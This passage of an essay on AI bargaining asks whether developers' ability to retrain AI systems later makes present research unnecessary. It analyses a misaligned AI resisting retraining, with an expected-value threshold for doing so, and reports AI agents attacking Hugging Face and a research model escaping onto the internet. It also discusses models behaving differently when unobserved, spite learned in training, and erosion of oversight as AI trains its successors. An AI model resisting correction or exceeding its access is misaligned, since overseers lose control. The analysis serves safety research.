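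Suppose A responds to a surrogate threat that B would lose 11 units by carrying out as if it were a real threat that B would lose 12 units by carrying out. Both give B the same chance of a concession, so B prefers the surrogate. If A refuses and B carries out the threat, B burns its supplies and nobody A protects is hurt. B would lose slightly less by carrying out the surrogate, but this gives it reason to increase its demands only very slightly. The developers could approve this as a rule for answering threats without making any exception to their ban on value changes. B would still have to believe that A will follow the policy.

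### AI systems that help to train their successors

An overseer can be present and well informed and still have little influence if AI systems do the work of training. Anthropic has published a measure of how much of its AI R&D work Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does most of a task while a human researcher supervises. The share rose from about 1% in March (Vlădescu, 2026, *Inteligența artificială își face urmași. Cât contribuie AI la construcția noilor variante*) to 26% in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). None of the activities that Anthropic analysed was fully autonomous.

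Claude agents also did the measuring. One identified about 15,000 research and development activities from internal messages and documents, another investigated how each had been carried out, and a third rated the AI's contribution on a six-level scale from none to full autonomy. Mistakes by the raters could make the ratings too high or too low, but if they make the same mistakes every month, the rise should still be real.

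Later in the year, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, made an independent check. It had access to Anthropic's training information, computing figures, unreleased results and staff between 12 August and 29 October. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was making about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the gain to the use of AI in research, with a great deal of uncertainty, and ruled out growth in computing power as the explanation. Researchers were still using the models mainly as assistants, but METR saw signs that the models' autonomous contributions could soon matter more.

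METR cautioned that its index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful to its conclusions, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. In May, METR (2026) had found that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey.

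Forecasts differ on how soon AI systems will build their own successors. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Vlădescu, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark used to expect AI systems that build themselves by the end of 2028 and now considers 2027 more likely. The investor Ben Horowitz is more sceptical. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) reported that he named four conditions for models to build better successors and said that none had been met.

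For bargaining, the share of the work AI does matters less than whether people still choose the aims and can judge the results. Suppose AI agents make 1,000 changes to a training run and staff read 50 of them. Staff then have a 5% chance of reading a change that makes the next model a harder bargainer. Other AI agents could check the remaining 950, and Chen and colleagues have shown that agents can find and repair faults faster than people can. This strengthens the objection, since it makes corrections easier. But in their study a Claude agent wrote the training data for repairing another Claude model. If both models thought a take-it-or-leave-it demand was sensible, neither would report it as a fault. A checker from a different company might, although models from several companies shared the habit of accepting the first offer.

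Faster development also leaves less time to test each model and act on the results. If a model generation takes two months instead of four, people who need six weeks to test how a model negotiates will have two weeks, rather than ten, to act on what they find.

### The pauses of 2026

For now, developers can still stop training. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI immediately halted some uses of its most advanced models in its research clusters, including runs in which they could execute code. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported on 26 August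 that the largest planned run was still on hold. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer.

OpenAI paused frontier model training again after a research model got onto the internet on 20 September. The pause lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*), and training resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Tests during the pause and a separate outside review found weaknesses in the systems that contain and monitor OpenAI's agents. The company says it has fixed these weaknesses. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in the same weeks.

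These are good evidence for Premise 6 as things stood in 2026. The company more than once stopped work it was paying heavily for, and it said that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays". But there was also clear pressure to continue. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that at the August briefing OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of an incredible feeling of urgency, both to advance the field and to prepare for the same development elsewhere.

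A pause, however, shows only that staff can switch off a training run on their own machines. It is little evidence that they could stop agents on customers' systems, and no evidence that they could retrain a system that was trying to keep its goals. The pauses also followed break-ins, which leave traces and victims. If a model had become a more stubborn negotiator instead, nobody would have had a comparable reason to stop the training.

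OpenAI has since tried to make stopping depend less on an emergency. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to release. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Such a review would be a natural place for a bargaining test, if a good one existed.

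AI agents already did part of the testing during the September pause, and OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. People would then rely on AI systems to tell them when to pause and to make the pause work, so their ability to pause could gradually weaken even as the written procedures grew stricter.

### A system that resists correction

A misaligned system might not accept correction. According to a passage discussed under *What misalignment looks like as capabilities scale*, an AI without a commitment to obeying humans would have no reason to let them remove what they see as mistakes in its goals. Developers would have to train it to accept changes even once it could prevent them.

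A small calculation shows why this could come as a surprise. Suppose a system values the future at 100 if it keeps its present goals, at 20 if the developer retrains it, and at 10 if it resists and fails, because the developer then also restricts it. If resistance succeeds with probability p, the system expects:

100p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 90p

The expected value of resisting exceeds 20, the value the system places on being retrained, once its chance of success p is above one ninth, or about 11%. With a 5% or 10% chance of success, the system cooperates, and the developer sees a model that accepts every correction. At 15% it resists, although its goals haven't changed. Offering the system something in return for cooperation, as Redwood Research proposes, would raise the threshold. If it valued being retrained at 40 instead of 20, it would resist only when its chance of success was above one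 third.

If retraining fails, the system keeps whatever disposition it had at that point. Clifton and his co-authors think it would be difficult to steer how a misaligned system behaves in conflicts. But they argue that developers might still influence cruder traits, such as whether the system likes conflict, through what they reward early on, before it starts behaving well only to get through training.

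Their example involves two systems trained in a shared environment, where the developers keep whichever scores higher. If both would score 10 but one spends a point to take three away from the other, it wins 9 to 7 and is kept, although it could have scored 10. Repeated often enough, this could teach a system to want its counterparts to lose. Developers who judged each system on its own score alone would avoid teaching this, and they wouldn't need to know what goals the systems would end up with. Clifton and his co-authors add that such spite would probably cause the most trouble if it extended to any opponent, which they consider more likely when a system has trained in several such environments.

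### When somebody else takes over

Retraining may still work but be controlled by someone who doesn't want to use it. A government could take control of a developer in a crisis, or a company could buy one, and find that a model that bargains hard suits its purposes. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models everywhere after a US government order restricting access, which shows how quickly a state can override a developer's choices. A defence ministry might instead order a developer not to change a model's behaviour because its officers had made plans that depend on it.

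A later government or owner could still revise the disposition. The new owners may also have better reasons for restraint than the old ones. If they want a conflict, though, AI research can't do much about it. Clifton and his co-authors write that when overseers endorse the conflicts their AIs fight, the problem is to make sure that overseers have no motive to start them. The loss of control would become permanent only if the new owners used the systems to make themselves impossible to remove.

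### Which losses give warning

| How control ends | Sudden or gradual? | Possible early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers die or lose contact | Sudden | Practice drills fail, or every backup overseer works in the same place |
| Decisions come too fast for consultation | Gradual | People review a shrinking share of large commitments before they take effect |
| AI advice misleads overseers | Gradual | Overseers almost never reject a recommendation, even when staff plant a bad one |
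| AI systems do most of the training | Gradual | The share of work that AI leads rises while staff find it harder to explain what changed between models |
| A system resists correction | Sudden, after a gradual rise in ability | Old behaviour returns after retraining, or the model behaves differently when it seems to think nobody is checking |
| A government or company takes over | Either | Someone new must approve changes, or a contract forbids updates without a client's consent |

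Anthropic's measure of the work that Claude leads is the only one of these signs with anything like a published data series, and it doesn't show whether people still understand the work. A developer could measure some of the others with little effort. For example, it could slip a reckless bargaining proposal into the recommendations its staff are asked to approve each month and count how often somebody objects.

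If people lose control gradually, there is no obvious moment to act, and each step may save money or time. Developers would therefore do better to decide in advance which figure will make them stop, as they would with a safety limit on a machine. If the loss is sudden, there is no time to decide, and what the systems do depends on the dispositions they already have and the instructions people left for them.

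## Does the chance to correct later mean the work can wait?

Even if developers keep every power the objection depends on and can still change how their systems bargain in 2030, research on AI bargaining might be urgent today. Waiting until 2030 makes sense only if people will do the research better then and will have lost little by waiting.

### The case for leaving it to later people

A commenter on *AI character is a big deal*, the forum version of MacAskill and Davidson's essay, makes a strong case for waiting. If humans stay in control while AI systems become ever more powerful, the commenter argues, they should leave such problems to people in the future, who will be far better placed to deal with them. The commenter thinks that people with aligned superintelligent advisers would find it relatively hard to ruin the future and wouldn't throw it away because of an accident of history.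 Early choices about AI character would then matter only if people stopped developing superintelligence for ever, which the commenter considers very unlikely. On this view, the work that matters now is keeping humans in control.

The comment is about AI character in general, but it applies to bargaining with little change. Later researchers would study the systems that actually negotiate with each other, while today's researchers have to guess what those systems will be like. AI assistants could also speed up the work, a point Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni raised against themselves in the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2022 sequence on AI conflict. They granted that capable, aligned assistants could plausibly make technical research drastically faster, and recommended that researchers give less priority to questions they can leave to such assistants. The point is stronger now, since the agents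 that Chen and colleagues tested took only hours to overtake the best human ideas for repairing models.

Suppose a question about commitments takes 10 researcher-years to answer now and would take half a year with good AI assistants. Answering it now wastes 9.5 researcher-years if nobody needs the answer before the assistants arrive. If there is a 5% chance that somebody will need it before then, starting now is worthwhile only if having the answer in time is worth more than 190 researcher-years (9.5 ÷ 0.05). An answer that might prevent a war is easily worth that much, but a better way to open a negotiation over office supplies probably isn't.

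The commenter's argument also depends on humans staying in control. Clifton and his co-authors point out that AI systems might become incorrigibly misaligned before they can contribute much to research on conflict, in which case nobody could hand the work to aligned assistants (*What if people lose control over retraining?*). In the discussion under *AI character is a big deal*, one of the essay's authors puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 10%. The same author accepts that work on AI character is worth less if alignment is very hard, because the work depends on a predictable link between the character developers aim for and the one they get. Someone pessimistic about alignment therefore has reason to expect less from both later assistants and attempts to shape dispositions now.

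### Will later AIs be good at this?

DiGiovanni argued in 2023 that researchers can safely leave some of these problems for later, but fewer than advocates of waiting suppose. One of his reasons is that skill at other problems may not carry over. An AI might be excellent at planning alone and at getting a group to contribute to a shared project, yet handle commitment races badly because they are subtle and unlike the problems it has practised on. He thinks it would be complacent to assume that early AGIs will definitely reason about such races better than human specialists.

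Some evidence from weaker systems fits this. In the market that Bansal and colleagues built, models that could write good software usually accepted the first proposal they received. But that is a fault in simple shopping, and a more capable system could take a few minutes to read everything specialists have written about commitment races. DiGiovanni's point is stronger when combined with the reason such races are dangerous, which is that an agent gains by binding itself before it has finished thinking. Even if an AI would reach the right answer after a month of study, it might commit itself on the first day. Someone would have to prepare a warning and give it to the AI before then.

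Handing research to AI assistants also takes preparation. In the Center's research agenda, DiGiovanni expects two bottlenecks. People will struggle to tell which tasks they can trust AIs to do, because nobody can check conceptual reasoning as quickly as a program, and data and software suited to the subject will be in short supply. The Center is therefore developing a benchmark that asks models, for example, to find and repair mistakes in theoretical claims, or to tell an important objection from one that merely sounds plausible. It plans to include the reproduction of the researchers' unpublished results, which a model can't simply recall. The Center also intends to collect convincing arguments that contain subtle flaws, and to write down open questions in a form that an assistant could take over.

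This preparation is much smaller than the research itself, so it supports a modified version of waiting in which a few people get ready to delegate. DiGiovanni also thinks a scheming AI is unlikely to sabotage research on safe Pareto improvements, since these make every party better off and a misaligned AI has no clear motive to prevent them. Delegating this research may therefore be safer than delegating research on keeping AI systems under control.

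### What people may settle before the assistants arrive

DiGiovanni's 2023 reasons also include the risk that a developer makes a bad decision about commitments and locks it into an early AGI. His example is a developer that trains its system to follow a fair policy and takes no other precaution. If another developer has trained its system on a different idea of fairness, as in Kokotajlo's story, the two systems would clash. DiGiovanni wants to know enough in advance to advise against such decisions.

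Retraining can reverse an AI system's decision to adopt a bargaining policy if the system hasn't yet used that policy to bind itself or its successors. Advice about commitments therefore has to come before anyone makes them, though advice about dispositions can come a little late.

Cooperative commitments may also need time to become credible. DiGiovanni says he is unsure how much this matters, but a small calculation suggests that it could. Suppose other states think there is an even chance that a developer always keeps its agreements, and otherwise expect it to keep 90% of them. After n agreements without a breach, their confidence that it always does so is:

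1 ÷ (1 + 0.9ⁿ)

It reaches 95% after 28 agreements, which takes seven years if the developer makes one important agreement each quarter. Better AI assistants could design the agreements, but they couldn't build the record any faster. They might make the record unnecessary if they found a way for outsiders to verify directly what a system will do. DiGiovanni's concern would then apply only to the time people need to test and trust the new method.

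The case for starting now is harder to make for safe Pareto improvements, because DiGiovanni agrees that AIs will probably adopt them by default. He argues only that this isn't overwhelmingly likely. AIs or people might rule them out by mistake, and general progress in AI may not produce careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. Even if nobody rules them out, AIs might not adopt them before a conflict starts. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a catastrophic conflict that a safe Pareto improvement would prevent, and a 90% chance that the AIs involved would adopt one by default. That leaves a 0.5% risk, and research that halved it would lower the risk by 0.25 percentage points. If millions of lives were at stake, that reduction could easily justify a small research group. The case is much weaker for someone who thinks such a conflict is a hundred times less likely.

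Expecting to correct an agent later can also undermine the correction, because a developer that is counting on a surrogate goal may let its agent demand more in the meantime. For example, A's developer might plan to add a surrogate goal in a few years and so train the agent to demand 60 units now, instead of the 50 it would otherwise have chosen.

DiGiovanni describes two conditions that B might set before it cooperates. Participation independence requires A to demand what it would have demanded if B had stayed out. An agent that demands 60 from everyone meets this condition. The stricter foreknowledge independence requires A to demand what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that B would stay out. A's agent fails this condition because it would then have asked for 50. Caspar Oesterheld, who helped develop the theory of safe Pareto improvements, gives the example of someone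 who will hand his resources to an AI in 20 years and meanwhile makes many decisions differently because he is counting on surrogate goals.

DiGiovanni doesn't know whether opponents would have good reason to insist on the stricter condition. If they would, developers need to watch their decisions for years before they adopt a surrogate goal, and researchers who waited until then to study the question would be too late. In this case, the value of starting early depends on an unanswered theoretical question, which is a reason to work on that question first.

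### Decision theories that don't correct themselves

The commenter expects cleverer advisers to correct earlier mistakes. This seems reasonable for mistakes about facts, which new evidence exposes. DiGiovanni, citing work by Cooper and colleagues, writes that attitudes towards decision theory, unlike factual mistakes, don't correct themselves.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) contains an older argument to the same effect about causal decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the action that will cause the best results. An agent that follows this theory will sometimes choose to abandon it, but it judges the replacements by the standard it already has. An agent with a poor decision theory may therefore not notice the problem and correct it.

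Suppose an agent learns on Monday that somebody will copy it on Tuesday and that the two copies will play one round of the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier tournaments. Each copy will get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If the agent keeps causal decision theory, each copy will reason that its choice can't affect the other's, so both will defect and get 1. But on Monday the agent can still influence both copies, since both will inherit whatever it becomes. It therefore changes itself into an agent that cooperates with its copies, and each gets 3.

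Now suppose somebody had already copied the agent on Sunday. Nothing the agent does on Monday can affect that copy, so causal decision theory recommends no change in how the agent treats it. The two defect and get 1 each, although they reason identically and would each have got 3 by cooperating. According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, an agent that changes itself will from then on act on whatever was best by its causal reasoning at the moment of the change. It will therefore keep defecting against the Sunday copy. More intelligence doesn't help, because the agent has made no error by its own standard.

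Something like this could matter in bargaining if two developers trained their systems on such similar data that the systems reasoned almost alike. Whether they then cooperated might depend on the decision theory each had acquired early on. One open question DiGiovanni lists is which attitudes towards decision theory would affect an AI's willingness to use safe Pareto improvements.

Using this example as an argument against waiting has two difficulties. First, the agent in the example has nobody to correct it, but the commenter assumes that people are still in control and could retrain it. They would have to want to, though, and specialists disagree about which decision theory is right. A defender of causal decision theory would say the agent does well to defect against the Sunday copy. DiGiovanni concluded in 2023 that researchers can't be confident there is a single right answer on which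 AGIs will converge, especially before they have to make high-stakes decisions. Second, DiGiovanni's own agenda leaves it to future AI assistants to answer the question about attitudes, because that question seems less urgent or harder to make progress on than the questions about what rules out safe Pareto improvements. If the assistants have inherited a questionable attitude, they may not be good judges of it.

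DiGiovanni's minimum precaution would take little effort. Developers would tell their AIs to be cautious about difficult problems in decision theory when the AIs think they must act without consulting anyone, and would make sure that overseers understand why. He admits this sounds obvious, but doubts that people can be relied on to do it.

### How one generation shapes the next

MacAskill and Davidson argue, against people who expect early choices to have no lasting effect, that these choices change the circumstances of later ones. A disposition could survive through the routes mentioned in earlier sections, which are training data, reluctant employees and AIs that help build their successors. How much survives depends on how much each generation keeps. If every new model retains half of its predecessor's tendency to make threats, less than 1% of the original tendency is left after eight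 generations, compared with 43% if every model retains nine tenths. Eight generations take 16 months at one every two months, roughly the spacing of recent Claude Opus models.

Nobody has measured this figure for bargaining. Two commenters on *AI character is a big deal* disagree about a related question. One argues that Claude's reinforcement learning tasks affect its behaviour much more than Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes the character Claude should have. The other replies that a character that is fairly stable before this training may survive it, and that the training may even strengthen some traits because the model learns from large amounts of its own output. Developers could test this by giving a model a distinctive bargaining habit, putting it through their usual reinforcement learning, and seeing how much of the habit remained.

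MacAskill and Davidson also expect early AI systems to change what people want. They note how much public attitudes to nuclear power, the pesticide DDT and facial recognition have shifted, and think opinion about AI is still easy to move. Opinion affects regulation, which they think is even more likely to depend on what came before. They can imagine society either criticising companies for letting customers fine-tune away a model's ethical limits or accepting it. People will also form their moral views partly in conversation with AI assistants, friends and mentors.

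Something similar could happen with negotiation. If businesses get used to agents that issue ultimatums, legislators might write rules for ultimatums instead of discouraging them, and nobody would ask for the agents to be retrained. The commenter who favours waiting can reply that well-advised people would notice such a habit and question it. But the habit would form before superintelligent advisers arrive, which will be at the end of the process.

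In the same discussion, one contributor, who co-wrote the essay, concedes part of the argument, saying that later work by slightly superhuman AIs will probably erase most of the direct influence today's work has on the character of superintelligence. This contributor expects today's work to have its influence through the period before superintelligence, when AI character will affect who controls the most powerful systems, how many companies are competing and whether countries trust each other. Another contributor expects this period, when capable but not overwhelmingly capable AI is widely used, to last months, years or even longer.

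The commenter's case is strongest if the interval is short and quiet. It is unlikely to be quiet for AI bargaining, because agents will start to handle large sums during it and rival states may fear being left behind. Some changes in the interval could also limit what people can decide later. *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, published by Forethought, as was MacAskill and Davidson's essay, lists several developments that could have extremely persistent effects, including institutions that AGI enforces, a global concentration of power, and an ability to alter oneself in lasting ways. Its author isn't very confident that these will happen, but thinks they are likely enough that work on steering them is very valuable. If AI systems enforced a treaty against everyone's later wishes, people could be wise, well advised and still in charge of their own AI, yet unable to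 change the treaty.

### Agreements that only uncertain parties will make

Waiting could also rule out some good agreements, if they are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares them to insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy against lightning, but only if they agree to it before lightning strikes.

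The main example is a deal between the United States and China before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up its own development and progress becomes extremely fast. Each country has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it take almost everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Forethought assumes that each country values resources by their logarithm, so that going from 10 to 100 units is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The value of the gamble is then:

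½ log 10,000 + ½ log 1 = log 100

Each country would therefore be as happy with a guaranteed 100 units as with the gamble. An equal split would give it 5,000.

This opportunity shrinks as one side pulls ahead, and once the outcome is certain, the loser has nothing to offer. If the United States had a 95% chance of winning, its gamble would be worth about 6,300 guaranteed units (10,000 to the power of 0.95), so it would refuse an equal split. China's gamble would be worth less than 2, so it would accept almost any offer. In Forethought's calculation, an equal split suits both sides only while each has between an 8% and a 92% chance of winning.

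Waiting would leave the loser relying on the winner's generosity, even if those who favour waiting are right that a wise and well-advised winner would share anyway. Forethought also values the deal for impartial reasons, because a future with two systems allows comparison and competition between them, and a single autocrat could impose narrow values on everyone.

The deal is hard to keep because, on the same numbers, a country that becomes sure of winning can gain 5,000 units by breaking its word, and the threat of sanctions would do little to deter it. Forethought suggests that the two sides could grow at the same pace and retaliate against small breaches, much as arms control treaties relied on satellites and inspections. They could also hand enforcement to AI systems that would retaliate even when doing so no longer served their owners, or jointly build an impartial force. Forethought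 is fairly unsure whether any of this would work, though more hopeful than not. Leaders might also find the methods too strange and untested to trust, which gives researchers a reason to develop them early. An enforcement system of this kind would be a commitment that retraining can't undo (*What if the commitment is held outside the model?*).

The case against early deals resembles the case for waiting. People would make enormous decisions before they were wise enough, and some would later see they had reasoned badly. In the 1990s, for example, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with hyperinflation and unfamiliar with shares, sold theirs almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

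Forethought suggests several protections. A person might have to show that they understood a deal before entering it, or be barred from staking more than, say, 10% of their future resources. The parties could let a future AI cancel a deal that was clearly unwise when they made it. Countries could limit an agreement to a fixed period, as the 1959 Antarctic Treaty did in effect by providing for a review after 30 years. But a deal that expires has to be renegotiated, and the stronger side will then get better terms, so both sides may race to be stronger by that date.

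Forethought favours a small number of early deals with safeguards, above all between great powers. Such a deal differs from a binding move in a commitment race because both sides agree to it and can see its terms. However, if the negotiators rely on AI agents that each hold out for 60%, the two countries could lose an agreement worth fifty times their alternative. Developers might be able to correct those agents a year later, but by then one country could already be too far ahead to need a deal.

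### Which work loses most from delay?

Fine-tuning the bargaining style of today's models is probably the work that loses least by waiting. Most of these models will leave service within a year or two, later developers can repeat the work with better tools, and the Center on Long-Term Risk avoids broad changes to bargaining partly because they could backfire. Clifton and his co-authors do see value in practising on current systems, because it teaches developers how to train cooperation, but this is a much stronger reason to run experiments than to perfect each release. Open-weight models are an exception, since their developers have only one chance to train them before publication.

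Assistants could formalise and extend most results on safe Pareto improvements later, but some questions about timing cannot wait. Developers need to know before they act whether the party that commits second has less influence over others' decision to join, and whether opponents will insist on foreknowledge independence. Researchers could reasonably work on these questions first.

Each time developers release a generation of models without tests, they miss a chance to improve the tests. Tests also go out of date, so a large test suite built for today's agents would be a poor investment if nobody maintained it. The experience of building tests, the annotated examples and the software remain useful for longer. Clifton and his co-authors recommend better measurements of how models cooperate, as well as research on the feedback that people give to AI systems in conflicts, which affects what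 those systems learn. Anyone who relies on later correction has a strong reason to want such tests, since developers can't correct a fault they haven't noticed.

Keeping options open takes little effort now and may be impossible later. A developer can put good explanations of safe Pareto improvements into its training data, or check a new rule about values for unintended effects on surrogate goals. DiGiovanni plans to collect scenarios in which early decisions rule out safe Pareto improvements and, if the scenarios have enough in common, turn them into a short checklist for AIs and the people who oversee them. He might drop the checklist if most of the risk comes from commitment races in general, which a list of precautions would do little to slow. Even then, companies could use the scenarios to learn what to avoid.

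Delay does the most harm to rules on irreversible commitments. If a rule comes two years late, the commitments made in those two years stay in force, and later research can't cancel them. Agreeing on a rule, such as the waiting period for commitments, may also get harder once it is clear who is best at binding themselves. Forethought's argument about insurance therefore applies to the rules of bargaining as well as to the resources at stake.
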